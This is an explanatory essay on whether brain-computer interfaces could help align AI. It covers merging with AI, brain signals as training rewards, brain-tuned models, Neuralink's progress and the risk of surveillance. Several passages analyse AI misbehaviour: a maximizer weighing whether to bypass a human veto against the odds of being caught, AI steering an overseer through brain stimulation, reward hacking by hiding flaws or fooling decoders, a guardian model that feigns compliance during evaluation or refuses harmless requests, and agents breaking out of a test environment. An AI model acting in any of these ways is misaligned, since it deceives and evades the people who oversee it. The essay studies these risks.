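Suppose the AI has 100 plans, each worth one unit by its own standard, and expects Ines to veto 20 of them. If it respects her veto, it gets 80 units. If it bypasses her veto, it gets 100, or nothing if people catch it and shut it down first. If the probability of being caught is p, bypassing the veto is worth 100 × (1 − p) on average, which is more than 80 whenever p is below 20%. If the AI's aims were closer to hers and she would veto only two plans, it would bypass her veto only when p was below 2%. Closer aims and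 better monitoring both help, and each partly makes up for weakness in the other. But a true maximizer would lose the incentive only if its aims matched hers completely or it couldn't expect to gain from the attempt.

An implant may change this sum very little. It could raise p by helping her notice a bad plan sooner. But the AI has an incentive to avoid her veto, and connecting it to her brain may give it easier ways to do so.

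The weakest assumption is that the AI is a maximizer. niplav adopts it for convenience, because the mathematics of other kinds of goal-seeking is unsatisfactory. Present AI systems have a mixture of habits from training, and many of these systems stop when told to. An AI that aimed only for a good enough result, or that cared only about the task in front of it, would often not need the last 20 units. But nobody knows how to specify such an aim precisely and make sure that a very capable system has it. A person can also be an obstacle to an AI that isn't a perfect maximizer, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke out of their test environment to complete an assigned task.

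A more promising reply is to make the AI unsure of what it should want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues modelled this idea in 2016 as a game about an off switch. Suppose the AI's only aim is to do what is good by Ines's standard, and it estimates a 60% chance that the cable is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Investing without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and dropping the plan is worth 0. If the AI asks and she knows the answer, she approves only in the good case, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Her veto now helps the AI achieve its own aim, so the AI has a reason to protect her ability to use it.

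This works only while the AI is uncertain and Ines judges better than it does. Consulting her is worth less once the AI thinks it can predict her answer or thinks she is often wrong. The arrangement also requires an AI that already aims at what she wants. This agrees with niplav's conclusion that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned or isn't a maximizer.

If the law required a human decision, the AI would need Ines to stay in her job and say yes. An AI with other aims would then gain less by removing her and more by influencing her.

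### Influence through stimulation

People have always had to deal with others trying to deceive them with words, and they have some defences, such as suspicion of flattery. niplav argues that they have no comparable defence against signals delivered straight to their neurons. The argument assumes that the link can write to the brain, that the AI has a reason to use it for influence, and that the AI can learn which stimulation has which effect. Only the third assumption can be tested with medical evidence.

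Stimulating the brain can produce behaviour that a person mistakes for their own. In the 1960s the physiologist José Delgado stimulated a patient's brain, which made the patient turn his head and look around. Each time, the patient gave a sensible reason, such as looking for his slippers. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. In one region, a weak current gave patients a strong wish to move, and a stronger current convinced some of them that they had moved when their muscles had not been active. In another region, stimulation made patients move, but they denied having moved.

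Deep brain stimulation can also affect what people want over months. A Dutch man with obsessive-compulsive disorder developed a passion for Johnny Cash's songs after surgeons implanted a stimulator, and went back to his old favourites whenever its battery ran down. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a more troubling case, that of a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. He could move but was manic when his stimulator was on, and was rational but bedridden when it was off. His doctors switched it off to ask which he preferred, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

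Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues reported that about two-thirds of 29 patients with Parkinson's disease felt unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert and colleagues searched more than 1,500 articles for evidence that deep brain stimulation alters personality or identity. They found that many ethicists repeated the claim but few first-hand studies supported it, and those studies often described a single patient. In a randomised trial of 251 patients, also reported in 2018, those who had stimulation as well as drugs showed better behaviour overall after two years than those who had drugs alone. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can also change personality, and patients often reduce their drugs after surgery, so a change that follows an operation is not necessarily caused by the stimulation.

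The cases show that stimulation can alter a person's wishes, but not that anyone can choose how. Nobody intended to make the patient a Johnny Cash fan, and no surgeon could reliably do it again. The stimulators delivered much the same pulses day after day into a region with many functions. An AI could vary the pulses, observe the result and try again thousands of times a day, and might learn far more than surgeons have. Nobody knows how far such learning could go. Shifting a manager's mood looks much easier than giving her a specific belief about a cable, but making her feel slightly more cheerful when she thinks about risk may be enough to steer her.

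Some researchers want interfaces to learn in roughly this way, for good reasons. *Towards Neural Co-Processors for the Brain* (2018) proposes devices that record from the brain, stimulate it and adjust themselves so that the device and the nervous system together minimise a cost function, a formula that scores how far they are from a goal. For a patient recovering from a stroke, the formula might measure how far her hand ends up from a cup. Whoever writes the formula decides what her brain will be trained towards, which is harmless when she wants to reach the cup but gives them serious power over her when the formula concerns her investments.

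The simplest protection is a link that only reads from the brain. niplav accepts that this would prevent direct takeover, though the AI would still learn about human psychology more quickly. It could then use that knowledge through a screen, where people have at least some defences. niplav adds that anyone who inspects an AI's inner workings also receives information that the AI might shape. A read-only link is still much safer, and today's speech implants are read-only. But it rules out any version of merging in which the AI's thoughts appear among the user's own.

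A compromise is to limit the stimulation with hardware that reaches only the touch cortex and can't exceed a fixed current. Software couldn't change either limit. A tap that Ines feels on her finger would then influence her about as much as a phone buzzing in her pocket. niplav doubts that these restrictions would be enough, because brain regions aren't isolated from one another, and points out that they make the link less useful. The doubt is reasonable for regions involved in mood or planning. It is less persuasive for a few electrodes in the touch cortex, although nobody has tested even those against an AI trying to exploit them.

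Another safeguard is to switch the device off before asking the person what they want, as the doctors did in the Dutch case. A joined system could do this regularly and treat the answer as binding. The method becomes less reliable as the brain adapts to the implant, and it only works if someone other than the AI controls the switch.

### An AI that owes its user loyalty

Even a well-designed switch is of little use if the company that controls it has other priorities. Nita Farahany asked how anyone could make sure that an interface was faithful to its user. She and two colleagues propose that AI interpreting brain signals should owe its user fiduciary duties, the kind that a doctor owes a patient or a lawyer owes a client (Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany, 2025). The law imposes these duties where one party has power over another who can't easily check what that party does. A person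 with an implant is in that position because she can't see how a model interprets her brain activity, and the model may act within milliseconds or respond to signals that she isn't aware of producing.

They propose a duty of loyalty, which forbids putting profit or anyone else's interests above the user's. A duty of care requires thorough testing and respect for the user's ability to decide for herself. A duty of confidentiality restricts who receives her brain data. Their draft statute would impose all three duties on any business that handles such data, and would also require the business to explain substantial decisions its AI makes from that data.

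They also want engineers to build the duties into the software. One model would decode the signals and propose actions, and a separate guardian model would check each proposal against written rules and block violations. Experts would train the guardian by rating its decisions in simulated cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a robotic arm for a paralysed person. The brain begins preparing a movement before the person is aware of intending it, so an arm that acted on this early activity would be faster. The guardian would let the system use the early activity to respond faster, but would keep the arm still until the person consciously intended to move, because the user's control takes priority over speed.

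The proposal protects users best against a company that would otherwise sell influence over them. If the maker of Ines's implant took money from the cable company, she could sue. The proposal offers less protection against the AI itself, because a court can't deter a maximizer that expects to escape detection. The guardian is also an AI that someone has to align. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that it might learn to look compliant during evaluation and behave differently afterwards, or might refuse so many harmless requests that the interface becomes useless. It would also have the same difficulty as Ines in judging a much more capable model, though it could at least work at the model's speed.

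Loyalty to someone's interests can also conflict with her control. If the guardian blocks a risky choice because it decides the choice is bad for Ines, the outcome follows its opinion of what is good for her rather than her own aim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest letting users overrule the AI, which restores her control but also lets her make the mistakes it was meant to prevent. Ines is also a fiduciary herself, because she manages a pension fund and must be loyal to the pensioners. An AI that was perfectly loyal to her might help her neglect them.

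Users can lose control over an implant even when it isn't used to manipulate them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recall an Australian woman with epilepsy whose implant predicted her seizures. She came to feel that it was part of her, but surgeons took it out after the company that made it collapsed. A duty of loyalty would not have kept the company in business, so a law meant to protect people like her would also have to make companies set money aside to maintain their implants.

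## Using brain data or enhanced people to align a separate AI

Many of these problems go away if the AI stays outside Ines's head. It can't steer her by stimulating her brain, and she won't need surgery to remove it if its maker collapses. Interfaces might still help align a separate AI by giving developers better information about what people want or by making the developers more capable. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* summarises a two-hour meeting of 16 researchers and specialists, who sorted the ideas into six clusters: extracting human knowledge, enhancing people, studying how people form values, interleaving human and AI thinking ("cyborgism"), emulating whole brains on computers, and using brain signals as a reward.

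Long argued that brain data could give AI systems more and better information about people. They learn from what people write and do, which reveals only a little of what goes on in people's heads. Someone answering questions on a computer for half an hour would produce far more data if they wore a brain-computer interface. The data might also be better. A system trained on people's sentences can learn to produce similar ones by an inhuman process, and then go wrong in situations its training didn't cover. Training it on a record of the thinking behind those sentences as well might lead it to process them more as a person does. But Long didn't know how much of the extra data would be meaningful.

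### Brain signals as feedback

Developers already train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate answers, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the chatbot towards answers with high predicted ratings. A brain signal could replace or supplement people's ratings.

One candidate is the error-related potential, a change in voltage that an EEG cap can detect when someone notices a mistake. It is involuntary, so the person doesn't have to press anything. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used recordings from 12 people who had watched a real robot make mistakes. A neural network learned to estimate, from two seconds of EEG, the probability p that the person had just seen an error. It was right 70% to 90% of the time for most of them. A simulated robot arm then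 had to carry a can past four obstacles. It received a reward for finishing, a penalty for collisions, and a brain-based reward of 1 − p.

Late in training, the arm with the brain-based reward succeeded in 39% of its attempts. An arm without it never succeeded, and one with extra hand-written rewards for staying close to an ideal path succeeded in 54%. The brain signal was therefore much better than almost no guidance, but it's unknown whether it would beat ordinary human feedback, because Kim and colleagues didn't train an arm on button presses. The 12 people also never watched the simulated arm. The software replayed their old recordings and needed a rule to pair them with the arm's movements, so part of the improvement may have come from that rule rather than from anyone's opinion of the arm.

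A later experiment varied how much the brain signal counted. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used this formula for the total reward at each step:

r_total = r_env + α(0.5 − p)

Here r_env is the reward or penalty from the task itself, and α is the weight of the brain signal. If α is 0.3 and the decoder's estimated probability of an error, p, is 0.9, the arm's reward falls by 0.12. If p is 0.5, meaning an error is as likely as not, the signal changes nothing. The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without the signal, 37% with a weight of 0.3, and 14% with a weight of 0.5. These averages are uncertain because the standard deviations were 32 to 45 percentage points.

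Kim and colleagues suggest that a heavy weight amplified the noise in the signal and made the arm too cautious. With a weight of 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions on average but also the fewest successes. Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), by contrast, got the best results at 0.7, the heaviest weight it tested. The thesis used 1 − p instead of 0.5 − p, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but anyone using such a signal would have to find the right weight by trial and error.

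Blood flow gives a slower signal, lagging five to seven seconds behind the brain's activity, which makes it hard to tell which action someone was reacting to. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) had 25 people watch or control a robot arm and two simple video games while a headband used infrared light to measure blood flow at the front of their brains. They used classifiers to predict from this signal whether the robot or game character was doing well. The classifiers scored 67% with two possible answers and 46% with three on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Adjusting a classifier to a new person with a little of that person's data improved the scores by 17% and 41% respectively. The experiment didn't train an AI on the classifiers' output.

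A third team tried to detect satisfaction. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed ten people 130 AI-generated images each, along with the prompts used to make them. Participants pressed a button to indicate whether they were satisfied. The best decoder predicted their choice from EEG recorded before the press and was right 81% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. The team then used the decoder to guide an image generator. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and the generator tried again, without any retraining. Participants reported being more satisfied, on average, than in the baseline conditions.

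This experiment also gives a rough idea of how much of the extra data is meaningful. The cap took 1,000 samples a second from each of 64 electrodes. At 16 bits a sample, that is 1.8 billion bits in half an hour. A participant could judge about 64 images in the same half hour, at 28 seconds per image, and her button presses would convey up to 64 bits about what she liked. A decoder that is right 81% of the time conveys about 0.29 bits per image, or 19 bits in total. A better decoder would extract more, but this one learned from the button presses, so it could at best reproduce them.

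Zhang and colleagues designed the system for people who can't easily speak or type, such as those with ALS, and for them 19 bits is much better than none. For everyone else, brain signals are useful only if they add information to a rating. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes recording EEG during ordinary rating sessions, at a small expected extra cost, and using an eye tracker to match each reaction to the words that caused it. If Ines rated a ten-page report on the cable as poor, the recording might show that her doubts began with a sentence about insurance on page six. She could underline the sentence instead, but she might not know which one had bothered her.

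### Whether a brain signal is harder to game

A brain signal, like a rating, is only a proxy for what people want. The goal is for the fund to pay its pensioners. Ines forms an opinion about whether it will, her brain reacts, electrodes pick up part of the reaction, and a decoder interprets it. If developers train the AI on the decoder's output, they reward anything that raises that output, whether or not it helps the pensioners.

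An error signal appears only when someone notices the error. Suppose a report on the cable mentions that the insurance doesn't cover storms, and the decoder estimates a 90% probability that Ines has seen something wrong. If the report leaves this out, the estimate is 10%. If the reward is 1 minus that probability, the first report gets 0.1 and the second gets 0.9, so training would teach the AI to hide flaws. Ordinary ratings create the same incentive. The AI might also learn to exploit the decoder, since small, deliberate changes to an input can make a neural network misclassify it. For example, an image might produce brain activity that the decoder classifies as satisfaction, even though the viewer isn't satisfied.

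Random decoding errors matter less than systematic ones because they average out over many examples. If a decoder is wrong at random a fifth of the time, it will still rate a good movement as good about 80% of the time and a bad one as good about 20% of the time, so a learning system can distinguish them with enough examples. But if the decoder always misses one kind of bad movement, more data will only reinforce the system's mistaken rating of that movement as good.

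Defenders can reply that two measures are harder to fool than one. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* suggests training the reward to predict both brain signals and explicit ratings, to make it more robust. Suppose a misleading report has a 20% chance of getting past Ines's rating and the same chance of getting past the decoder. If the two fail independently, the report gets past both only 4% of the time. But if it works by deceiving Ines, both will usually fail together, and the chance stays close to 20%. Using both measures therefore protects best against careless ratings and faulty decoders, and hardly at all against an AI that is good at deceiving people.

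Brain signals might still reveal doubts that people don't express. A tired rater may approve an answer that makes her uneasy, or approve one because it flatters her. A recording could also measure several reactions at once, such as amusement, disgust and boredom, which people find hard to rate separately. Long was unsure whether this would be much better than asking for a score from 1 to 10. Researchers would also have to match signals to feelings, probably by asking people how they feel. Brain data would be most useful where ratings are least reliable, but Zhang and colleagues left out the images that a participant rated differently on a second look, because mixed feelings don't produce a clear enough signal to decode.

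Developers could also keep brain signals out of training and use them only to check the trained AI. They would train the AI on ratings, then record people's brain activity while they read a sample of its answers and look for unease that the ratings had missed. Training wouldn't reward the AI for suppressing the signal, so the signal should remain informative for longer. It would become less informative if developers kept revising the AI until the unease disappeared.

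### Training a model to resemble a brain

Researchers could instead use brain recordings to change how a model works internally. When a neural network processes a word or an image, it produces a pattern of activations, called a representation. If "dog" and "wolf" produce similar patterns and "dog" and "invoice" don't, the network treats dogs and wolves as alike. Researchers can compare these similarities with those in human brain recordings.

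To make a speech model more like a brain, researchers record people listening to stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow, and play the same stories to the model. They then train the model so that its activations better predict the listeners' brain activity. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) classifies this as process supervision, which means training a model on the steps towards an answer as well as the answer. It is meant to discourage shortcuts. The paper mentions image software that called a cow on sand a camel because it had learned to rely on the background.

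The method has improved models' handling of language. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) trained models on recordings from several people together, which cut the fMRI data required to a fifth. This training also increased the models' resemblance to brain activity by up to 50% and improved their performance on tasks that depend on meaning. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained some models to resemble brain recordings more, and others to resemble them less while still predicting text. The models trained to resemble the recordings less did worse on language tasks than models that kept their resemblance. Those trained to resemble the recordings more did better, especially with meaning and grammar.

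Researchers call this resemblance "brain alignment", but a model could have it without pursuing what people want. It could, for example, closely match a swindler's brain activity. Mineault and colleagues looked for evidence that training on brain data makes AI safer and found no clear demonstration. One team had trained language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions and seen no benefit, perhaps because it had too little data. The 2025 and 2026 results are about language skills, so they don't show a safety benefit either.

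Cost is another obstacle, because text and ratings are cheap. Mineault and colleagues think brain data is worth collecting when behaviour doesn't reveal the information, for example when people can't explain an intuition about whom to trust, or when brain data gives more bits per dollar. Their benchmark is ten bits per second, Zheng and Meister's estimate for human behaviour. In their survey of devices, speech implants reached up to 13 bits per second, fMRI about 7, spelling by EEG 1.3 and infrared headbands 0.08. EEG reached 17 when users chose between flickering lights, but that reveals little beyond which light someone is looking at. Because fMRI scanners need special rooms and technicians, the best candidates for large-scale data collection are implanted electrodes, electrodes on the brain's surface and ultrasound.

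They recommend first testing whether existing fMRI data can improve a large language model. They then suggest recording a few people for tens or hundreds of hours each during games that involve cooperation and moral choices, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy. They also call for larger projects over about seven years, including better recording devices and a simulation of the whole mouse cortex. They describe many of the approaches they survey as speculative and say that the field needs a better theory of when imitating the brain makes AI safer. They advise identifying and reproducing particular good traits rather than copying people wholesale, since people wage war and favour their own groups.

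### Whether the brain holds values that can be read

Reproducing good values is harder if the brain doesn't store final values separately from plans and habits, and niplav doubted that it does. This is equally a problem whether the AI is separate from the brain or joined to it.

Neuroscientists understand part of the brain's reward system well. Certain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, fire more when something turns out better than expected and less when it turns out worse. Mineault and colleagues suggest that researchers might work backwards from this signal to how much a person values an outcome. If Ines expected an outcome worth 5 units and her neurons signalled +2, the outcome was worth 7 to her. But researchers would need to know what she had expected and to record from deep in her brain.

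They also couldn't assume the answer would stay the same. People want many things at once, including food, sleep and affection. Water stops being rewarding once a thirsty person has drunk enough, and what people find rewarding also changes as they age. Learned rewards such as money are even less well understood. The best evidence that a brain can turn a learned standard into a reward comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and as it practises, its dopamine neurons respond to whether its singing sounds better or worse than expected. People's moral and aesthetic standards may work in a similar way, but nobody has shown that they do.

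Even a perfect record of what someone finds rewarding wouldn't be a record of their values. A woman trying to quit smoking finds cigarettes rewarding and wishes she didn't. An AI that served her reward system would buy her cigarettes even if she had told it she wanted to quit.

Brain data can also fit very different goals equally well. In a study that Mineault and colleagues cite, a language model trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting people's brain responses to podcasts. If brain data can't distinguish between these two goals, it may not distinguish between concern for pensioners and fear of embarrassment.

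Long's argument can survive this, because information that rules out some mistaken theories of what a person wants is useful even if nobody can read her values directly. If Ines rejects the cable, her choice fits both explanations, but a recording might show that she was thinking about an old project rather than about the pensioners. That would favour embarrassment without proving it. A conversation with her might do the same, so brain data would be most useful where she couldn't or wouldn't give the real reason.

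### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Better information about human values, like a faster link between brains and machines, doesn't help much if the AI's goals don't include acting on those values. A successful swindler understands his victims' hopes very well and uses that knowledge to cheat them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) distinguishes the problem of giving an AI the right goals from the problem of making sure that it keeps pursuing them. It also discusses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If the thesis is true, an AI could learn everything about human values and use it only to predict how people will try to stop it.

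Brain data could make an AI less likely to defer to people. In the off-switch game, the AI has less reason to consult a person once it is confident that it can predict their answers, and brain data might make it confident before its predictions are accurate enough.

Supporters can correctly answer that a reward affects what an AI pursues as well as what it knows. This is the main reason to use brain signals as feedback instead of just adding them to the training data. But an AI rewarded for a signal may learn to pursue the signal itself, so this answer depends on solving the proxy problem.

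A more ambitious reply is to copy whatever makes people care. One idea from the 2023 workshop was to find out whether the brain has innate structures that help people develop moral reasoning, build something similar into an AI, and raise it somewhat like a child. Mineault and colleagues point out that satiety might also make an AI safer, because an AI whose rewards shrank as it collected more of them would gain little by going to extremes. Engineers could give an AI satiable rewards without studying the brain, but studying it might show them how to balance many such drives. The idea is attractive because it concerns motives rather than information, but it is much further from being tested than the work with EEG caps.

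### More capable researchers

If a lack of good ideas is holding up alignment, more data about people won't be enough, and it might make more sense to enhance the researchers. The workshop's examples include interfaces that let researchers share concepts directly, with their context, and general improvements in thinking that would speed up safety research. This method avoids having to find values in the brain or use a brain signal as a reward, but it needs devices that improve healthy minds, and present implants mostly restore lost abilities.

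One objection, which also applies to faster overseers, is that AI developers could use the devices too. Suppose that at the present pace dangerous AI is ten years away and a way to align it is fifteen years away. If enhancement doubles the speed of both kinds of research, dangerous AI arrives in five years and the solution in seven and a half, which is still too late. If it doubles only the speed of alignment research, the solution arrives in seven and a half years, two and a half years before dangerous AI. Enhancement therefore has to help alignment more than it helps AI development. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes the balance as uncertain, and says that a technology that does more for capabilities than for alignment should perhaps not count as an approach to alignment.

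One reply is to give the devices only to alignment researchers. According to the workshop's summary, keeping a technology confidential could reduce the risk but makes development harder. Confidentiality might also be impossible if other companies are working on the same thing or if investors want access. Even if only alignment researchers had the devices, some of their discoveries would help AI companies make better products. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

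Another reply is that more capable people would see the danger more clearly and be better at agreeing to slow down. Some might, but intelligence hasn't stopped the people now building AI from racing each other, even though several of them say they are worried. A researcher who thought twice as fast would still work for a company that was afraid of losing, so the benefit depends at least as much on what people use their abilities for as on how much the interface improves them.

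## Whether interfaces could arrive in time and who would have them

Enhanced researchers, faster overseers and joined human-machine systems can help only if the interfaces exist before AI becomes too capable for humans to control. The interfaces would have to be powerful, safe enough for healthy people, and widespread. They are not yet powerful. Neuralink's latest claimed record, 11.32 bits per second in October 2026, is only slightly better than most people manage with a mouse, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.

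### How many people have an implant

Three people received Neuralink's implant in 2024, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a French guide to the company's announcements. Twelve had one by September 2025, and 21 people had enrolled in trials by January 2026. On 25 November the company reported "30+ participants", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025) describes Neuralink as the leader in funding and media attention, but far behind more experienced firms that entered the market earlier.

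Everyone with a Neuralink implant is taking part in research. Trials in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates test whether paralysed people can control a computer by thought. Other US trials test control of a robotic arm, and a synthetic voice for people who have lost their speech. The US Food and Drug Administration rejected Neuralink's first application for human trials in 2022 and let the company start only after it had addressed the agency's safety concerns (Santhosh, 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials*).

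In November 2026 the FDA allowed a pivotal trial of Neuralink's implant, which is meant to produce the evidence for an application to sell the device. The trial will enrol a limited number of people with ALS and measure whether the implant makes them more independent in daily life. Silverman notes that permission for a trial isn't approval of the implant, and that Neuralink has not announced the trial's size or length. None of these trials tests enhancement. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for healthy people once the device has proved consistently safe in patients. That work probably can't start in earnest for several years.

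Musk has been far too optimistic about production. In July 2024 he predicted a thousand patients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, and Neuralink has reached about 3% of that. On the last day of 2025 he promised large-scale production and almost fully automated surgery within a year, but from late January to late November 2026 the number of participants grew by roughly one a month. He also said that someone would receive Blindsight, Neuralink's implant for blind people, before the end of 2025. Nobody had received it by autumn 2026, when he said it was ready and needed only the regulators' permission.

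A technology can improve even while its developers miss their target dates. After some of the implant's threads pulled out of Arbaugh's brain, Neuralink made changes that it says improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants. iXBT reports that the company has also trained a general decoding model on data from more than 50,000 hours of implant use. The model cut calibration for some participants from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. Few healthy people would put up with a device that needed daily calibration, so such improvements matter for wide adoption even if they don't increase bandwidth.

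If the number of people with implants doubled every year from 30, it would reach about a million after 15 years and eight billion after 28. Sustaining that growth would be extraordinary for something that requires brain surgery, and even then most people would not have an implant until the 2050s.

Merge Labs hopes to avoid the surgery, but it has further to go. Its co-founder Alex Blania told Core Memory that there is still a lot of scientific risk and that "it will probably take many years". The first device might sit on the dura, inside the skull, and only a later one might work from outside the head. Before starting the company, Blania and his partners consulted a wide range of scientists and concluded that no existing approach would lead to what they wanted. They had a company to promote, but if they were right, the number of people with today's implants is a poor measure of how close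 anyone is to merging with machines.

### Whether healthy people could safely have one

According to Vance, Arbaugh controlled a screen with a stick held in his mouth before his operation. He therefore stood to gain a great deal from an implant that works as well as a mouse, but someone who can already use a mouse would take the same surgical risk for almost no benefit.

In January 2026 Neuralink reported no serious device-related adverse events among its 21 participants. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because even if the true risk were 13% per person, the chance of seeing no such events would be 0.87^21, or about 5%. A trial needs thousands of participants to rule out a risk of one in a thousand. The neurosurgeon Jaimie Henderson gave an infection rate of 3% to 5% for an earlier implant. At that rate, a million operations would cause 30,000 to 50,000 infections. Robots and better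 designs may reduce the rate a lot, but regulators will want to see the reduction in patients first, and some harms take years to appear.

Other implants spread slowly. Surgeons first stimulated a deaf person's hearing nerve with an electrode in 1957, and the FDA approved a cochlear implant for adults in 1984. Doctors experimented with deep brain stimulation in the 1960s, and the FDA approved it for tremor in 1997. Brain-computer interfaces have been similarly slow, with almost three decades between the first implant in a paralysed person and Neuralink's pivotal trial. Laser eye surgery spread much faster. American surgeons were performing more than a million operations a year within about a decade of the first ones in the early 1990s. But the operation takes minutes, doesn't enter the skull, and noticeably improves people's sight by the next morning. An interface would probably need to be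 almost as easy to get as laser eye surgery, and much more useful than a phone, to spread that fast.

### How soon AI might automate its own research

Advocates of merging need to know when AI will outgrow human control, but nobody can predict when that will happen. Forecasts of when AI will do its own research are a rough substitute, because progress could become much faster after that. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Both companies benefit from seeming close to such a breakthrough, though they also see unreleased systems that outsiders don't.

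The slow view comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with a record of accurate predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100 and, if that happened, expected it around 2050. Treating 2050 as the date with a 50% chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100, gives a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though combining medians this way is only roughly legitimate. The survey defined AGI demandingly, as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could automate AI research, and become hard to control, well before it met that definition. The institute has also said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

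If Clark is right, interfaces will almost certainly be too late. By the end of 2028 Neuralink might have finished its pivotal trial, and Merge Labs might have begun testing its methods in patients. If the experts are right, there could be time for several generations of devices. Faster AI could also speed up work on interfaces, by designing electrodes or finding a way to get Merge's proteins into neurons, but a five-year safety study would still take five years. And if people relied on an AI to design a device that writes to their brains, they would have to trust that AI before the device could protect them from it.

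### Whether a late start is still worthwhile

Even if interfaces arrived in time, they would not be enough if their users soon fell behind AI. Kurzweil expected them to give people a couple of extra decades, but that period would start when the interfaces arrive, not when everyone has one. If the number of users doubled every year, the last people would receive their implants about 28 years after the start, when the first users would already have fallen behind. Recent AI doubling times also suggest a much shorter period than Kurzweil's, of a few months or years.

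Supporters can reply that the research takes few people and little money away from AI safety. Surgeons, electrode designers and ultrasound experts could not easily switch to studying neural networks, and investors hoping to sell a treatment for paralysis would not otherwise have funded alignment research. People can also find the work worthwhile without expecting AI to develop slowly. If there is a 25% chance that AI takes long enough for interfaces to matter, the protection is worth a quarter of what it would be worth if slow AI were certain, and patients benefit in any case.

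This is a good argument for letting the work continue, but a weaker one for funding it with money meant for AI safety. The two fields compete a little for money and staff. OpenAI could have spent its share of Merge's $252 million on safety research, and modern decoders need machine-learning engineers, whom AI companies also want. It would be worse if people felt less need to slow AI down because they expected an implant to save them. The argument also assumes that interfaces do no harm while everyone waits, but whether they do depends on who gets them first.

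### If only some people have a link

Musk and OpenAI both talk about interfaces for anyone, but neither has explained who would pay. Core Memory estimates that making enough gene therapy for one adult brain would now cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, if not far more. At $200,000 each, treating eight billion people would cost $1,600 trillion, more than ten times the world's annual output. Manufacturing costs usually fall with scale. Musk said in 2020 that he hoped to get the price of a Neuralink implant, including surgery, down to a few thousand dollars, but many people earn less than $3,000 a year.

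Unequal access matters only to the extent that the devices work. An implant that only matches a mouse gives its owner no advantage over someone using a mouse. If a link made its user a far better investor or negotiator, though, early users could use that advantage to get the next version sooner, and linked people could not keep each other in check, as Musk hopes, until others caught up. Many expensive technologies eventually reached most people. Mobile phones went from a luxury to a necessity in about twenty years, and nobody seized power in the meantime because they owned one. Powerful interfaces might be different because a company's staff could use them to get better at keeping its lead, which a phone company can't do by using its own phones.

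A cheap implant could also leave people unequal, because its maker would control the software and might sell faster thinking by subscription or give its own executives a better version. If everyone's implant depended on one company's servers, whoever took over the company would control the AI, as Musk feared in 2016, and have access to users' brains.

### The risk of lasting totalitarian rule

Jack Rafferty's *A New X-Risk Factor* (2020) argues that brain-computer interfaces make permanent totalitarian rule more likely. It builds on work by the economist Bryan Caplan, who asked in 2008 why totalitarian governments have not lasted. Some lost wars, and others softened after the founder died because the successors were less committed, as in the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao. Such governments also struggle to find out who is loyal, because people who fear the police hide what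 they think. A regime that looks secure can collapse within weeks once people stop hiding their views.

An interface that could read attitudes would expose dissent before anyone acted on it. One that could write to the brain might also punish disloyal thoughts or make obedience feel good. If officials had implants too, a ruler could choose a successor who would never soften. Another country could still defeat the regime, but there might be nobody left at home who wanted change.

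Present devices can't test loyalty, and even much better ones would probably make many mistakes. Suppose a regime tests a million officials, of whom 1% are disloyal, with a scanner that is right 90% of the time. It will catch 9,000 of the 10,000 disloyal officials and accuse 99,000 loyal ones. A dictator might still use such a test, though it would be too inaccurate for a doctor to use. Stalin's police arrested enormous numbers of innocent people, and the fear this caused helped keep him in power.

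A better objection is that dictators don't need brain implants to watch people. Phones, cameras and AI that reads everyone's messages already reveal a great deal without surgery, so interfaces might add little to the danger of surveillance that AI creates anyway. They might add more to a dictator's ability to change what people want, because propaganda and prison do that unreliably.

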